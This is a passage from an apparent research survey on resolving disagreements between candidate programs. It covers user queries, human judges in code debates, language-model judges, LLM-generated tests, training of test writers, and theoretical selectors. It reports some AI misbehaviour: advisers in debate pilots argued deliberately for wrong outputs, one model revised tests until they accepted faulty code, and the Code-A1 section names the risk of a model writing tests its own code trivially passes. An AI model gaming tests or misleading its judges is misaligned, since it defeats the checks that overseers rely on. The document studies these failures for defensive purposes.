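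In the study, fifteen people with programming experience each did three tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five, and they could run the programs themselves. They did one task without TiCoder's tests, one in which they judged two proposed outputs, and one in which they supplied two outputs. TiCoder removed any program that contradicted their answers before showing them the rest.

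Participants completed 40 percent of the tasks correctly without the tests, 84 percent when they judged proposed outputs, and 64 percent when they supplied outputs. Only the difference between 40 and 84 percent was statistically significant. Judging outputs and supplying them both made the work feel easier, and neither had a significant effect on the time it took.

One task was to find the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct output is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, presumably because they looked for the first gap and forgot about 0.

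Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them, but those errors were easier to see. One test, for example, treated "Hello_world" as all lowercase. Showing 0 and 3 side by side, as in a disputed instance, should make people less likely to accept a wrong output just because it looks plausible, but the study didn't test that format.

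A wrong answer does more damage in TiCoder than in APEL. If a user answers 3 when the correct output is 0, TiCoder removes every program that outputs 0, including the correct one, and later answers can't restore it. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a question.

They also tested TiCoder on a larger scale with a simulated user who always knew the correct output. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's first program was correct 70 percent of the time. This rose to 81 percent when the user judged one proposed output, and to 84 percent when the user supplied one output. Supplying the correct output is more informative because it rules out every other output, while "wrong" rules out only one. In the user study, however, participants did better on average when they only had to judge. A simulated user who never makes mistakes will make asking for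 the output look better than it is.

### Choosing between two readings of a sentence

Sometimes the dispute is about what the specification means. A programmer who writes that a number must be "positive" may or may not want to allow zero. A *formalisation* translates such a sentence into a condition that a computer can check, such as x > 0 or x ≥ 0. These two formalisations differ only at x = 0, so the programmer can choose between them by saying whether zero is acceptable.

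Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) use this method in a system called Monty, described in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. In one example, a routine inserts an item into a list. The sentence to formalise states that if the position is valid, the list will contain the new item at that position afterwards. A language model writes several formalisations. Two of the most plausible ones differ only when the item is "null", which Java uses to represent the absence of a value. One handles this case correctly, but the other crashes.

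Monty allows for errors in the program, because the sentence may be there to expose a bug. It has a model translate each formalisation back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. From the formalisations that match well enough, it picks the best one that the program satisfies in testing and the best one that the program fails. If it finds both, it generates a case on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen.

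In the experiments, a program that used the correct formalisation simulated the programmer, so the results don't show whether real programmers would answer correctly. The question also came up rarely. On the main set of 416 tasks, only nine reached this step with a correct formalisation still available. Monty chose correctly in all nine with one language model and in seven of nine with another. Nine tasks are too few to show how much the questions help.

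### Asking about a class of inputs

Each method so far asks the user about a concrete case. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, argue that this is a poor way to find out what people want. Working out the correct output for a table or a crowded photograph is tedious and easy to get wrong, and programs that agree on every case the user has seen may still differ on others. Their system, Socrates, instead asks multiple-choice questions about a whole class of inputs.

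For example, three programs each add a column to a table with the sum of the first two columns. One keeps every row, one first removes rows that start with a negative number, and one first removes rows that start with zero. Socrates describes a table with two rows and two columns, in which the first row starts with −1 and the second with 0. The user then chooses what the output should look like:

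- It has two rows.
- It has one row, which starts with 0.
- It has one row, which starts with −1.

The second column could contain any numbers, so the answer applies to every table that fits the description. The user doesn't have to add anything up or type out a table.

Formally, a question consists of a condition φ on the input and several possible descriptions of the output, ψ₁ to ψₖ. Each candidate program must meet exactly one of these descriptions on all the inputs that satisfy φ. If H is the set of candidates and Hⱼ contains those that meet ψⱼ, the share of candidates that any answer is sure to remove is

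1 − max |Hⱼ| / |H|,

where the maximum is over the k descriptions. In the example this is 1 − 1/3, so every answer removes two of the three programs. Socrates looks for a question that removes many candidates, with a penalty for complicated wording. To keep the search manageable, it first chooses φ to separate as many pairs of programs as possible. It then sorts the programs into a few groups of similar size and finds a short description of each.

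A suitable class can be hard to find. The greedy coin program uses too many coins for both 6 and 10, while the threes-first program uses the fewest possible for 6 but too many for 10. If a class contains both amounts, neither "fewest coins" nor "too many coins" describes what the threes-first program does across the whole class. The class would have to be narrower or the descriptions more complicated.

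Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with earlier methods on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data files and images. The correct program was always among the candidates, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. Socrates found the correct program in every task. On the tasks with tables and data files, SampleSy found it in 78 percent and LearnSy in 76 percent. SmartLabel found it in 86 percent of the image tasks.

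The simulated user made no mistakes, so human error can't explain these differences. The earlier methods mostly failed because they were limited to questions about a fixed collection of inputs. Once the remaining programs agreed on all of those inputs, the methods picked a program at random. A method that can generate new inputs could continue, and such methods exist for numbers and short texts. Barnaby and colleagues note that it is much harder to generate a realistic photograph that meets an exact set of conditions. Describing the photograph in words avoids the need to generate it.

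The evidence about human error comes from a separate study with 18 computer science students. They answered Socrates' multiple-choice questions and worked out the outputs for concrete inputs chosen by the earlier methods.

| Type of task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, concrete inputs | Seconds per question, multiple choice | Seconds per question, concrete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
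| Tables | 94% | 87% | 61 | 99 |
| Data files | 78% | 54% | 60 | 71 |
| Image editing | 88% | 58% | 46 | 39 |
| Image search | 92% | 58% | 26 | 21 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48 | 56 |

The overall difference in accuracy was large and statistically significant. The difference in time was significant only for tables, which the students had to type out.

The mistakes on concrete inputs had several causes. One student counted two messages for an address that had three. In an image task, students had to select a bicycle that was small, out of focus and partly hidden behind other objects. In a task to list each object's name with its ID number, a student left out an object that had no ID, while the correct output included it with an empty value. The excerpt of the instructions that Barnaby and colleagues print doesn't mention missing IDs, so the student may have understood the task differently.

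The students in this study had to write the output themselves, as in the version of TiCoder where people did worse. Someone judging a disputed instance only has to compare two finished outputs. If one list includes the missing ID and the other doesn't, the judge will at least notice the question. The study therefore gives a good reason not to make people write outputs, but it doesn't show that questions about classes are better than a choice between two concrete outputs.

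Socrates also needs more access to the candidates, because it has to analyse their code to prove how they behave on a whole class of inputs. It does this for small special-purpose languages, and only up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. A tester may only be able to run a neural network or a large program on particular inputs. Socrates uses a language model, GPT-4o, to translate its formal questions into everyday English, and nothing checks the translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of mistranslation negligible because the questions use a small, simple vocabulary.

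### Judging what code does

The methods above work because the person knows what the output should be. A person who has to work out what a piece of code does is in a much weaker position. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small 2024 pilots that deliberately put people in this position, to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that no human expert does.

Five people with no programming experience saw a function's code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. In some cases, two language models debated the question, each defending one of the outputs. In others, a single model acted as an adviser and argued for an output chosen at random. The judges could question the models and search the web.

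| Pilot | Questions | Model | Correct with debate | Correct with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both wrong verdicts in the debates of the first pilot were about the same function, which looks like a program for writing a number in a given base. Correct code would divide the number by the base at each step, but this function subtracts the base. For the number 8 and base 3, it writes down the remainders of 8, 5 and 2 after division by 3, which are all 2, and outputs 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 in base 3. Anyone who recognised the function's purpose and worked out what it should output would have chosen wrongly. If the task had been to judge whether the function was correct, the same knowledge would have exposed the bug.

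With ten verdicts of each kind per pilot, the differences between debate and a single adviser could easily be due to chance. The author was more concerned that the judges did so well with a single adviser, because the experiment was meant to test whether debate protects people from models that can mislead them. These models could not mislead the judges. GPT-4 Turbo defended wrong outputs with vague claims, at one point appealing to the "metaphorical" meaning of the code. On easy questions, Claude 3 Opus often refused to argue for a wrong output or changed sides, and on harder ones it also made mistakes when defending the correct output. The average confidence figures for the second pilot imply that only two of its ten single advisers were arguing for the wrong output.

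The judges often decided by looking for contradictions. One adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5 and wouldn't explain why. Some judges worked through the code themselves. The judges rarely used the web search, and when they did, some searched for variable names, which mean nothing outside the function. A more capable dishonest model could have invented rules for the programming language and stuck to them, and the judges would have needed good searches to find out. For these reasons, the author considered the setting invalid and did not treat the results as evidence against debate.

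## Settling the instance by asking a language model

A language model can take the person's place as judge, and it is cheap enough to go through thousands of disputed instances. How well it does depends on which of three tasks it gets:

- It can read the code of both programs and pick the one that looks correct.
- It can predict the correct output for an input, which a tester then compares with the programs' outputs.
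- It can choose between two outputs that the tester obtained by running the programs.

In the coin example, a model that reads the greedy program may approve it, because the rule is well known and works for almost all real currencies. A model that has to predict the fewest coins for 6 must find the best payment itself. A model that chooses between the two outputs only has to compare 4 + 1 + 1 with 3 + 3.

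### Choosing between outputs from real runs

*S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) picks one of many programs written for the same contest problem by having a model choose between their real outputs. Before making this choice, the system runs each program on the examples in the problem statement and gives the model up to two chances to correct the program.

1. A model writes some test inputs. S\* runs every program on them and puts programs with the same outputs into one cluster.
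2. For each pair of clusters, S\* takes one program from each and asks the model for inputs on which the two will differ.
3. S\* runs both programs on those inputs and shows the model the results. The model picks the better program, whose cluster gets a point.
4. S\* picks a random program from the cluster with the most points.

Suppose the three clusters contain the greedy program, the threes-first program and a correct one. The correct program should beat the greedy program on an input such as 6 and the threes-first program on an input such as 7, which gives it two points. Whichever wrong program wins the remaining comparison gets only one. The size of a cluster doesn't affect its score, so a single correct program can beat ten that share a mistake, even though it would lose to them in a majority vote.

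Li and colleagues compared ways of selecting a program by having four models write eight programs for each LiveCodeBench problem from August to November 2024. Every method first discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, and the simplest then picked one of the rest at random. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with each model's programs. The averages are recalculated from the four models' figures.

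| Way of selecting | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| Generated tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| Model judges whole programs | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| Model chooses between outputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 57.5 |

The paper reports 55.6 for the model that judges whole programs, which differs only by rounding. For generated tests, however, it reports 53.1, which is below the 53.8 for the examples alone. Li and colleagues conclude that generated tests do not help because the model predicts too many outputs wrongly.

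The four models' results don't support that conclusion. Generated tests helped three of the four models, by 1.1 to 3.2 points, and made no difference to the fourth. The four figures would have to add up to almost nine points less for 53.1 to be right. Unless one of the four figures is a misprint, generated tests helped nearly as much as a model that judged whole programs.

Choosing between real outputs still did best for all four models. It beat judging whole programs by 1.0 to 2.8 points, but Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

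GPT-4o mini made all the choices in the last row. QwQ gained the most from this, 5.4 points, although it was much better than GPT-4o mini at writing the programs. A weaker model can therefore be a useful judge of a stronger one's outputs, at least on problems like these.

Li and colleagues also compared S\* with an ideal judge that finds a correct program whenever there is one. On CodeContests, a set of 165 harder problems, S\* solved between 73 and 90 percent as many problems as the ideal judge would have, depending on the model. With OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, it solved 48.5 percent of the problems, compared with 58.2 percent for the ideal judge.

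### Why predicted outputs are the weak point

A generated test consists of an input and an expected output. In the *Nexus* experiment, the expected output was wrong in 80 to 91 percent of the faulty tests on six sets of tasks. Predicting an output is much more work for the model than writing a plausible input, because it has to carry out the whole computation without running any code.

A wrong prediction doesn't always favour the wrong program. Suppose one program correctly pays 102 with 26 coins and another uses 27. If the model predicts 31, both programs fail the test. Only a prediction of 27 favours the wrong program. As with the vote of a third program, a wrong prediction rarely matches the wrong program's output when many outputs are possible, but always does when there are only two. This may explain why generated tests helped in Li and colleagues' experiment despite their errors.

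*Nexus* also describes a way to improve the predictions. Four agents with different instructions criticise each proposed output, for example by looking for edge cases or tracing a likely algorithm by hand. A model then writes a program for the task, the system runs it on the same input, and the model reconsiders any prediction that doesn't match the program's output. With GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, 58 percent of the expected outputs were correct, compared with 46 percent for an earlier method that relied on discussion alone. But the program is only a pseudo-oracle, and if it contains the model's misreading of the task, it will confirm a wrong prediction.

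### Tests that copy the program's mistakes

Many methods show the model the program under test. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey, covers 20 methods in which a model writes the expected result. Of these, 75 percent put the program in the prompt and only 30 percent include a specification. If the program is wrong, the model may mistake its faulty behavior for the intended behavior.

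Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, 2024) tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. They paired correct and deliberately damaged code with right and wrong assertions (statements of the expected result) and asked the models which assertions were right. The models tended to follow what the code did, and in some conditions they were right less than half the time. They did up to 13 points better on average when they wrote an assertion themselves. These models judged one assertion at a time and had no rival output to compare it with, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results for S\*.

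Showing the model more of the program can also help. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took tests that expose 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions and asked two older models to replace them. A replacement counted as correct if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The models succeeded 54 percent of the time when they saw the whole faulty class, the unit of Java code around the bug, and about 40 percent of the time when they saw less. Part of the gain came because more assertions compiled. Faulty code can also contain comments that reveal its purpose. In one example, a comment specifies an independent copy of an object, but the code lets the copy share data with the original.

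Newer models still carry mistakes from code into the tests they write for it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used five models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each programming task, they had a model write ten programs and kept the one with the least obvious fault. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25 percent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected 14 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Even 25 percent is low, partly because a test must both use an input on which the program fails and predict the right output. A distinguishing input is already one on which at least one of the programs is probably wrong.

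In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 changes to three large Python libraries and introduced small faults that the libraries' own tests miss. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code, then ran each test on both the faulty and the original version.

| The test passes on | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
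| Only the faulty version | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Only the original version | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Neither version | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A test can be used to choose between the versions only if it passes on exactly one of them. Between 78 and 87 percent of the tests that did so passed on the faulty version, so choosing at random would have been more accurate.

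Much of this is due to the procedure, which gave the model up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, as existing tools of this kind require. This encouraged changes to any test that exposed the fault. In one case, the fault reversed a check in SciPy so that an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that passes only if the error is raised. Of the tests that accepted a fault, 83 to 91 percent still did so at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed.

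The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. But a judge can avoid the problem by not looking at the code, since the specification, the input and the two outputs are often enough to settle a disputed instance.

### Training models to write correct tests

Models can also learn to predict outputs better. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model by scoring the tests it writes. In the first stage, the model earns a point if a known correct program passes its test. Trivial tests can meet that rule, so in the second stage a wrong program that the model recently wrote must also fail the test. Starting with the stricter rule doesn't work well, because a small model almost never earns a point and so has little to learn from.

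The two stages correspond to two quantities in a formula for choosing among N programs, at least one of which is correct. The system picks the program that passes the most of K independent tests. Let α be the probability that a correct program fails a test because the expected output is wrong. Let δ be the probability that a correct program passes and a given wrong one fails, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is greater than α, then

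Pr[a wrong program is chosen] ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

Hoeffding's inequality applies here too, with δ − α in place of the average score g. For two programs with δ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, it takes 150 tests to bring the risk below 5 percent. If every expected output were right, 67 would be enough. But α can be greater than δ when the model has misunderstood the problem, and then more tests may make the wrong choice more likely.

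Xu and colleagues saw the largest effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 5.6 percent of the problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems. Using its own tests to choose among 16 attempts raised this only to 5.8 percent. After training, it solved 12.3 percent in one attempt and 20.5 percent when it used its own tests to choose among attempts.

A model with 7 billion parameters wrote useful tests even before training. On LiveCodeBench, using the tests to choose among its programs raised its score from 28.6 to 43.0 percent before training and from 37.0 to 48.8 percent afterwards. A separate model trained to score answers reached only 43.0 percent when choosing among the programs written after training. The training requires a correct program for every problem, but the trained model can write tests without one.

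If one model earns points for both its programs and its tests, it can cheat by writing tests that its own programs easily pass. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two models against each other. The code model earns points by passing tests, and the test model by writing valid tests that the code fails. Half of the test model's score depends on validity and half on difficulty. Training became unstable when only difficulty counted, and the tests became trivial when only validity counted.

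In another version of the training, the test model supplied only inputs, and a correct program supplied the outputs. When this model then had to write complete tests, 11 percent were correct, compared with 16 percent before training and 27 percent with the full method. Practice in finding difficult inputs evidently doesn't teach a model to predict outputs. Even for the largest test model, with 7 billion parameters, only about 37 percent of tests were correct after the full training.

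Showing the test model the code helped in this setting. Without the code, the code model learned less, and its score on a set of short Python tasks fell from 72.7 to 68.7 percent. This is probably because the test model earned points for making the code fail, while a correct program checked its predictions. For a problem about finding three numbers that add up to zero, the test model learned to try lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. That input exposed a program that had passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated triples.

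### Deciding whether a difference was intended

The old and new versions of a changed program are two solutions, but the only specification may be a few sentences about the change. Most changes are supposed to alter some outputs, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a bug. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that uses a language model to decide which differences the programmer intended.

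Testora has a model write tests for the changed code and runs them on both versions. It repeats any test that gives different outputs, to rule out chance, and shortens the test as far as it can. The model then reads the description of the change, the programmers' discussion, the code, the documentation and both outputs, and answers five questions:

1. Is the difference noteworthy, or is it a minor matter such as formatting or the wording of an error message?
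2. Is it likely to come from randomness in the program?
3. Does the test use only the functions that the project offers to its users?
4. Are the inputs allowed by the documentation?
5. Does the difference match what the programmer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if it is noteworthy, repeatable and unintended, and if the test uses public functions with permitted inputs. Most of these conditions filter out instances that are not worth judging, just as compiler testers discard programs with undefined behaviour.

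In one SciPy example, the change was meant to let a function accept more kinds of array, but its result for the same data went from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The model correctly classified this as unintended. In another example, only the last few digits of a result changed, and the change was described as improving precision, so the model classified the difference as intended.

Pradel measured the method on 164 differences labelled by hand, 25 of them unintended. When GPT-4o-mini answered only the question about intention, it found 91 percent of the unintended differences, but only 24 percent of its reports were right. With all five questions, it found 60 percent, or 15 of the 25, and 58 percent of its reports were right, with about 11 false alarms. GPT-4o was right in 69 percent of its reports but found only 40 percent of the unintended differences.

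An unintended difference can also mean that the old version was wrong. Testora found 30 changes with unintended effects in four Python libraries. In 19 of them, the programmers had introduced a bug. Pradel reported 13 of these bugs that were still present, and developers confirmed 10. In the other 11 changes, the programmers had fixed a bug without knowing it. For example, a change meant to make pandas faster also stopped it from crashing on certain tables with missing values. To decide which version is right, someone still has to compare the outputs with what the function is supposed to do.

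### Ranking disagreements for people to check

A model can also help without giving the final verdict. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which disagreements people should look at first. It tests software that implements internet protocols, the published rules by which mail servers, web servers and other machines exchange data. GPT-5 reads a protocol's standard section by section and copies out each sentence that restricts the inputs. It then writes tests that barely satisfy or barely break each rule, and the system keeps the tests on which implementations disagree.

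The model next reads the disagreements in small batches, explains each one and scores from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug. The system groups disagreements that test the same side of the same rule and puts the highest scores first. People usually review only the top case in each group, and only if its score passes a threshold, generally 8.

Asking a language model reduced 1,059 disagreements across five protocols to 144 cases for review. Singha and colleagues reported 42 bugs, of which developers have acknowledged 26 and fixed 18. In one of the reported bugs, the mail server Mailpit let a client start a second message before finishing the first, which the standard forbids and most other servers refuse. The reviewers rejected cases where the standard allows several behaviours or where the difference came from a setting. They also combined related cases into one report, so 42 out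 of 144 does not measure the model's accuracy.

An overly high score wastes some of a reviewer's time, and an overly low one may hide a real bug. Neither error leads to a bug report against a correct program unless the reviewer also makes a mistake.

### When the judge shares the programs' mistakes

A judge may misread the specification in the same way as whoever wrote one of the programs, especially if the judge is the same model that wrote it. A verdict for that program is then weak evidence, just as a vote from a third program is weak evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes.

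Running the programs helps keep the judging model from repeating one kind of mistake made in writing them. If a model misjudges where a loop stops, the real output may show that the loop stopped too early. But if the request for "the youngest player" doesn't specify how to handle ties, the outputs only show the result of each reading. A model that wrote its program to return a single name will probably also choose a single name when it judges.

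The S\* results include one case of a model judging its own programs. GPT-4o mini's choices added 3.2 points to its own score and 2.2 to 5.4 points to the other three models' scores. These gains show no obvious penalty for judging its own work, but four figures from single runs are too few to rule one out.

A judge from a different model family may help, although different models also give many of the same wrong answers. Giving the judge information that the program's author didn't have or didn't use probably helps more. Testora supplies the documentation of every function in the test, and *CornerCase* attaches the sentence of the standard that the test came from. The judge can then compare the outputs with that text and rely less on its own idea of what the program should do.

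None of this helps if all the candidate programs contain the same mistake, because the judge never sees a case on which they agree.

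## Moving a hard dispute to smaller inputs

A distinguishing input doesn't help if nobody can tell which output is correct. In 1982 Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if its correct output is impossible to determine, or possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her examples include programs written to find an unknown answer and programs that produce more output than anyone can check.

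Suppose a machine has 100 switches, and a quick test shows whether any given setting of them is safe. Two programs count the safe settings, and their totals differ by one. A reference program that tested a billion settings per second would need about 40 trillion years to test every setting. There is also no obvious short proof that would settle the dispute. A list of safe settings could prove that the lower total is too low, but it would need more entries than that total.

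Other instances have outputs that are too large to read. For example, two simulations of the air over a city may each output a billion temperatures. A computer can easily find the first temperature on which they differ, but whether it should be 14.2 or 14.3 degrees may depend on most of the simulation.

Sometimes a solution produces only one artefact, so there is no smaller input on which to compare two solutions. If a city asks two teams to design a bridge for a particular site, that site is the only input, and a judge has to compare the two designs in full.

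Where smaller inputs exist, a dispute over one of them is easier to judge, but settling it may not settle the original dispute, as with the two programs that disagreed about paying 102 and 6. For some problems, however, a rule connects the answer on a large input to the answers on smaller ones. A judge can use such a rule to trace the original dispute to an input small enough to check.

### Tracing a dispute about coins

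Let W(a, C) be the number of ways to pay the amount a with coins from the set C, ignoring their order. For W(6, {1, 3, 4}), program A outputs 4 and program B outputs 5.

Some payments of 6 contain no 4, so they use only 1s and 3s. The others contain at least one 4, and removing it leaves a payment of 2. Therefore

W(6, {1, 3, 4}) = W(6, {1, 3}) + W(2, {1, 3, 4}).

The judge runs both programs on the two smaller problems. A outputs 3 and 1, and B outputs 4 and 1. Each program's answers add up to its original total, but the programs disagree about W(6, {1, 3}). The judge splits that count the same way and continues until the answer is obvious.

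| Disputed count | Splits into | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W(6, {1, 3, 4}) | W(6, {1, 3}) + W(2, {1, 3, 4}) | 4 = 3 + 1 | 5 = 4 + 1 |
| W(6, {1, 3}) | W(6, {1}) + W(3, {1, 3}) | 3 = 1 + 2 | 4 = 1 + 3 |
| W(3, {1, 3}) | W(3, {1}) + W(0, {1, 3}) | 2 = 1 + 1 | 3 = 2 + 1 |
| W(3, {1}) | | 1 | 2 |

There is only one way to pay 3 with coins worth 1, so B is wrong. If B had output 3 and 1 in the first round, the judge could have stopped there, because 3 + 1 is not 5.

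In this small example, the judge can also confirm A's total. The programs agreed on W(0, {1, 3}), W(6, {1}) and W(2, {1, 3, 4}), and each is clearly 1. Working back up the table gives 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 1 = 4. In a larger dispute, the answers the programs agree on may be too hard to check. The judge then needs some other reason to believe them, such as a promise that one of the programs is right on every input.

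A computer can count coin payments quickly without this method, but the method also works for the 100 switches. The number of safe settings is the number with the first switch on plus the number with it off. The judge runs both programs on these two smaller problems, moves to one on which they disagree, and then does the same with the second switch. After at most 100 rounds, every switch has a fixed position and the quick test settles the dispute.

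### Why the dispute always moves

A problem is *downward self-reducible* if a computer can quickly work out its answer on an input from its answers on smaller inputs. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (Gajulapalli, Ghentiyala and colleagues, 2025) allows any measure of an input's size that goes down at each step, not just its length, because this is closer to how people design such methods. In the coin example, the step from W(6, {1, 3, 4}) to W(6, {1, 3}) keeps the amount but removes a coin.

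They also require that the measure start no higher than some fixed power of the input's length, which keeps the number of rounds manageable. The rule for coins meets this requirement only if the amounts are small. An amount of one trillion takes only 13 digits to write, but subtracting 3 at a time could take over 300 billion rounds.

To see why a judge can always continue, suppose A and B give different answers on an input y. The judge applies the rule to y twice, first using A's answers on the smaller inputs and then using B's.

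- If the two results differ, A and B must have given different answers on some smaller input that the rule uses. The two calculations are identical until they reach the first such input, and the dispute moves there.
- If both results are the same value b, at least one solution gave a different answer on y, so it has contradicted its own answers on smaller inputs. If one of the solutions is right on every input, the rule must have produced the correct answer from that solution's answers, so b is correct. The judge accepts the solution that gave b.

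The process must end, because each move leads to a smaller input and the rule answers the smallest inputs without using any others. The argument also works if the wrong solution isn't a fixed program and changes its answers from one run to the next, as long as the judge records them.

If there are at most d rounds and the rule uses at most t smaller answers in each, the judge needs at most 2dt runs beyond the original two. For the switches, d is 100 and t is 2, so the limit is 400 runs. To apply the same rule without the programs' answers, the judge would have to follow both branches every time, testing all 2¹⁰⁰ settings. The judge uses the disagreement to choose which branch to follow, as a learner does when tracing a false total in refereed learning.

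### Which problems have such a rule

Many difficult problems are downward self-reducible. Satisfiability is one, because fixing a variable as true or false leaves a smaller formula. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen, 2022) also gives the example of the permanent, a number that is computed from a table and is generally very hard to find.

Games with a limited number of moves also have such a rule. A player can force a win if some move leads to a position from which the opponent cannot escape. Suppose two chess programs disagree about whether White can force checkmate within 50 moves. The judge runs both programs on every position White can reach in one move and picks one on which they disagree. It then does the same for Black's replies and repeats this, alternating between the two sides. With about 30 legal moves in each position, the judge needs about 6,000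 runs to reach a position where it can look for checkmate directly.

Factoring whole numbers probably has no such rule. Harsha and colleagues proved that if knowing the factors of smaller numbers made factoring easy, factoring would belong to a surprisingly small class of search problems called UEOPL. They treat this as evidence that knowing the smaller factors doesn't help. A judge rarely needs such a rule anyway, because if one program outputs "prime" and another outputs a factor, a single division shows whether the factor is correct.

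### Selectors

Hirahara (2015), in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, studies the general task of finding the right answer given two solutions, at least one of which is *honest*, meaning right on every input. An efficient procedure that does this is called a *selector*. It receives an input x and can run both solutions on x and on any other inputs it chooses. If the solutions agree on x, their answer must be correct, so the selector only has to settle disagreements.

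A *deterministic selector* makes no random choices and is always right. A *probabilistic selector* may make random choices and must be right with probability at least 2/3. The judge can make the chance of error as small as needed by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. Both definitions are for yes-or-no problems, but the argument in the second-to-last section also works for other outputs.

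Hirahara used the procedure that follows a dispute to smaller inputs to prove that every downward self-reducible yes-or-no problem has a deterministic selector. Only problems in PSPACE have deterministic selectors. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, however long the computation takes.

The proof of this limit turns the selector into a game. One player argues for "yes" and makes up the first solution's answers as the selector requests them, while the other argues for "no" and does the same for the second solution. Whichever player defends the correct answer can win by answering every question correctly, because the selector must then reach the right verdict whatever the opponent does. So determining which player can force a win solves the original problem. A computer can do this by trying the players'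 possible answers one after another, reusing the same memory.

The hardest problems in PSPACE, those to which every other problem in the class translates efficiently, all have deterministic selectors. One example is deciding who wins certain games of limited length. But a selector for a harder problem doesn't guarantee one for an easier problem, because it needs answers to the harder problem's questions, which solutions to the easier problem may be unable to supply.

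### Finding a difference in outputs too long to read

Random choices allow selectors for even harder problems. The class EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which is at most 2 raised to a fixed power of the input's length. EXP^NP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if it also gets immediate answers to questions such as whether any choice of values makes a given formula true. Hirahara proved that the hardest problems in EXP^NP have probabilistic selectors.

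In a simpler problem, we can write each choice of true and false for a formula's variables as a row of ones and zeros. The task is to find the largest row, read as a binary number, that makes the formula true. If one solution gives 1011 and the other gives 1001, the judge tests 1011. If 1011 makes the formula true, the solution that gave 1001 is wrong, because 1011 is larger. If it doesn't, the solution that gave 1011 is wrong.

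In the EXP^NP version, a short description specifies a formula with exponentially many variables, so the rows are too long for any judge to read. The judge can still find the first digit where they differ by repeatedly determining which half contains it. This requires a way to compare corresponding halves of the two rows without reading them.

The second halves of 1011 and 1001 are 11 and 01. A half with digits u and v defines the line u(1 − z) + vz, which equals u at z = 0 and v at z = 1. The line for 11 is the constant 1, and the line for 01 is z. At z = 5 their values are 1 and 5, so the second halves must differ. The first halves are both 10, and both give −4 at z = 5. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random z from a large range almost always reveals a difference.

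For longer rows, the judge uses polynomials with more variables and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime. An honest solution can supply the polynomial's value at any point, because computing it is also an EXP^NP problem. A dishonest solution might supply values that don't come from such a polynomial, but random tests detect this unless nearly all the values fit one.

Once the judge finds the first differing digit, it can tell which row is larger. It then uses further random tests, which Hirahara adapted from a 1991 proof by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, to check whether that row makes the enormous formula true. The selector therefore settles a dispute between two exponentially long outputs by examining only a small number of values.

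Probabilistic selectors also have a limit, since they exist only for problems in a class called S₂^exp. For a problem in this class, two parties each give an exponentially long text to a judge who has exponential time, and either party can choose a text that guarantees the correct verdict, whatever the other submits. Hirahara left open whether selectors exist for the hardest problems in S₂^exp. The same question was open for NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP lies inside EXP^NP, whose hardest problems have selectors, but the hardest problems in NEXP may not have them.

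### Choosing among more than two

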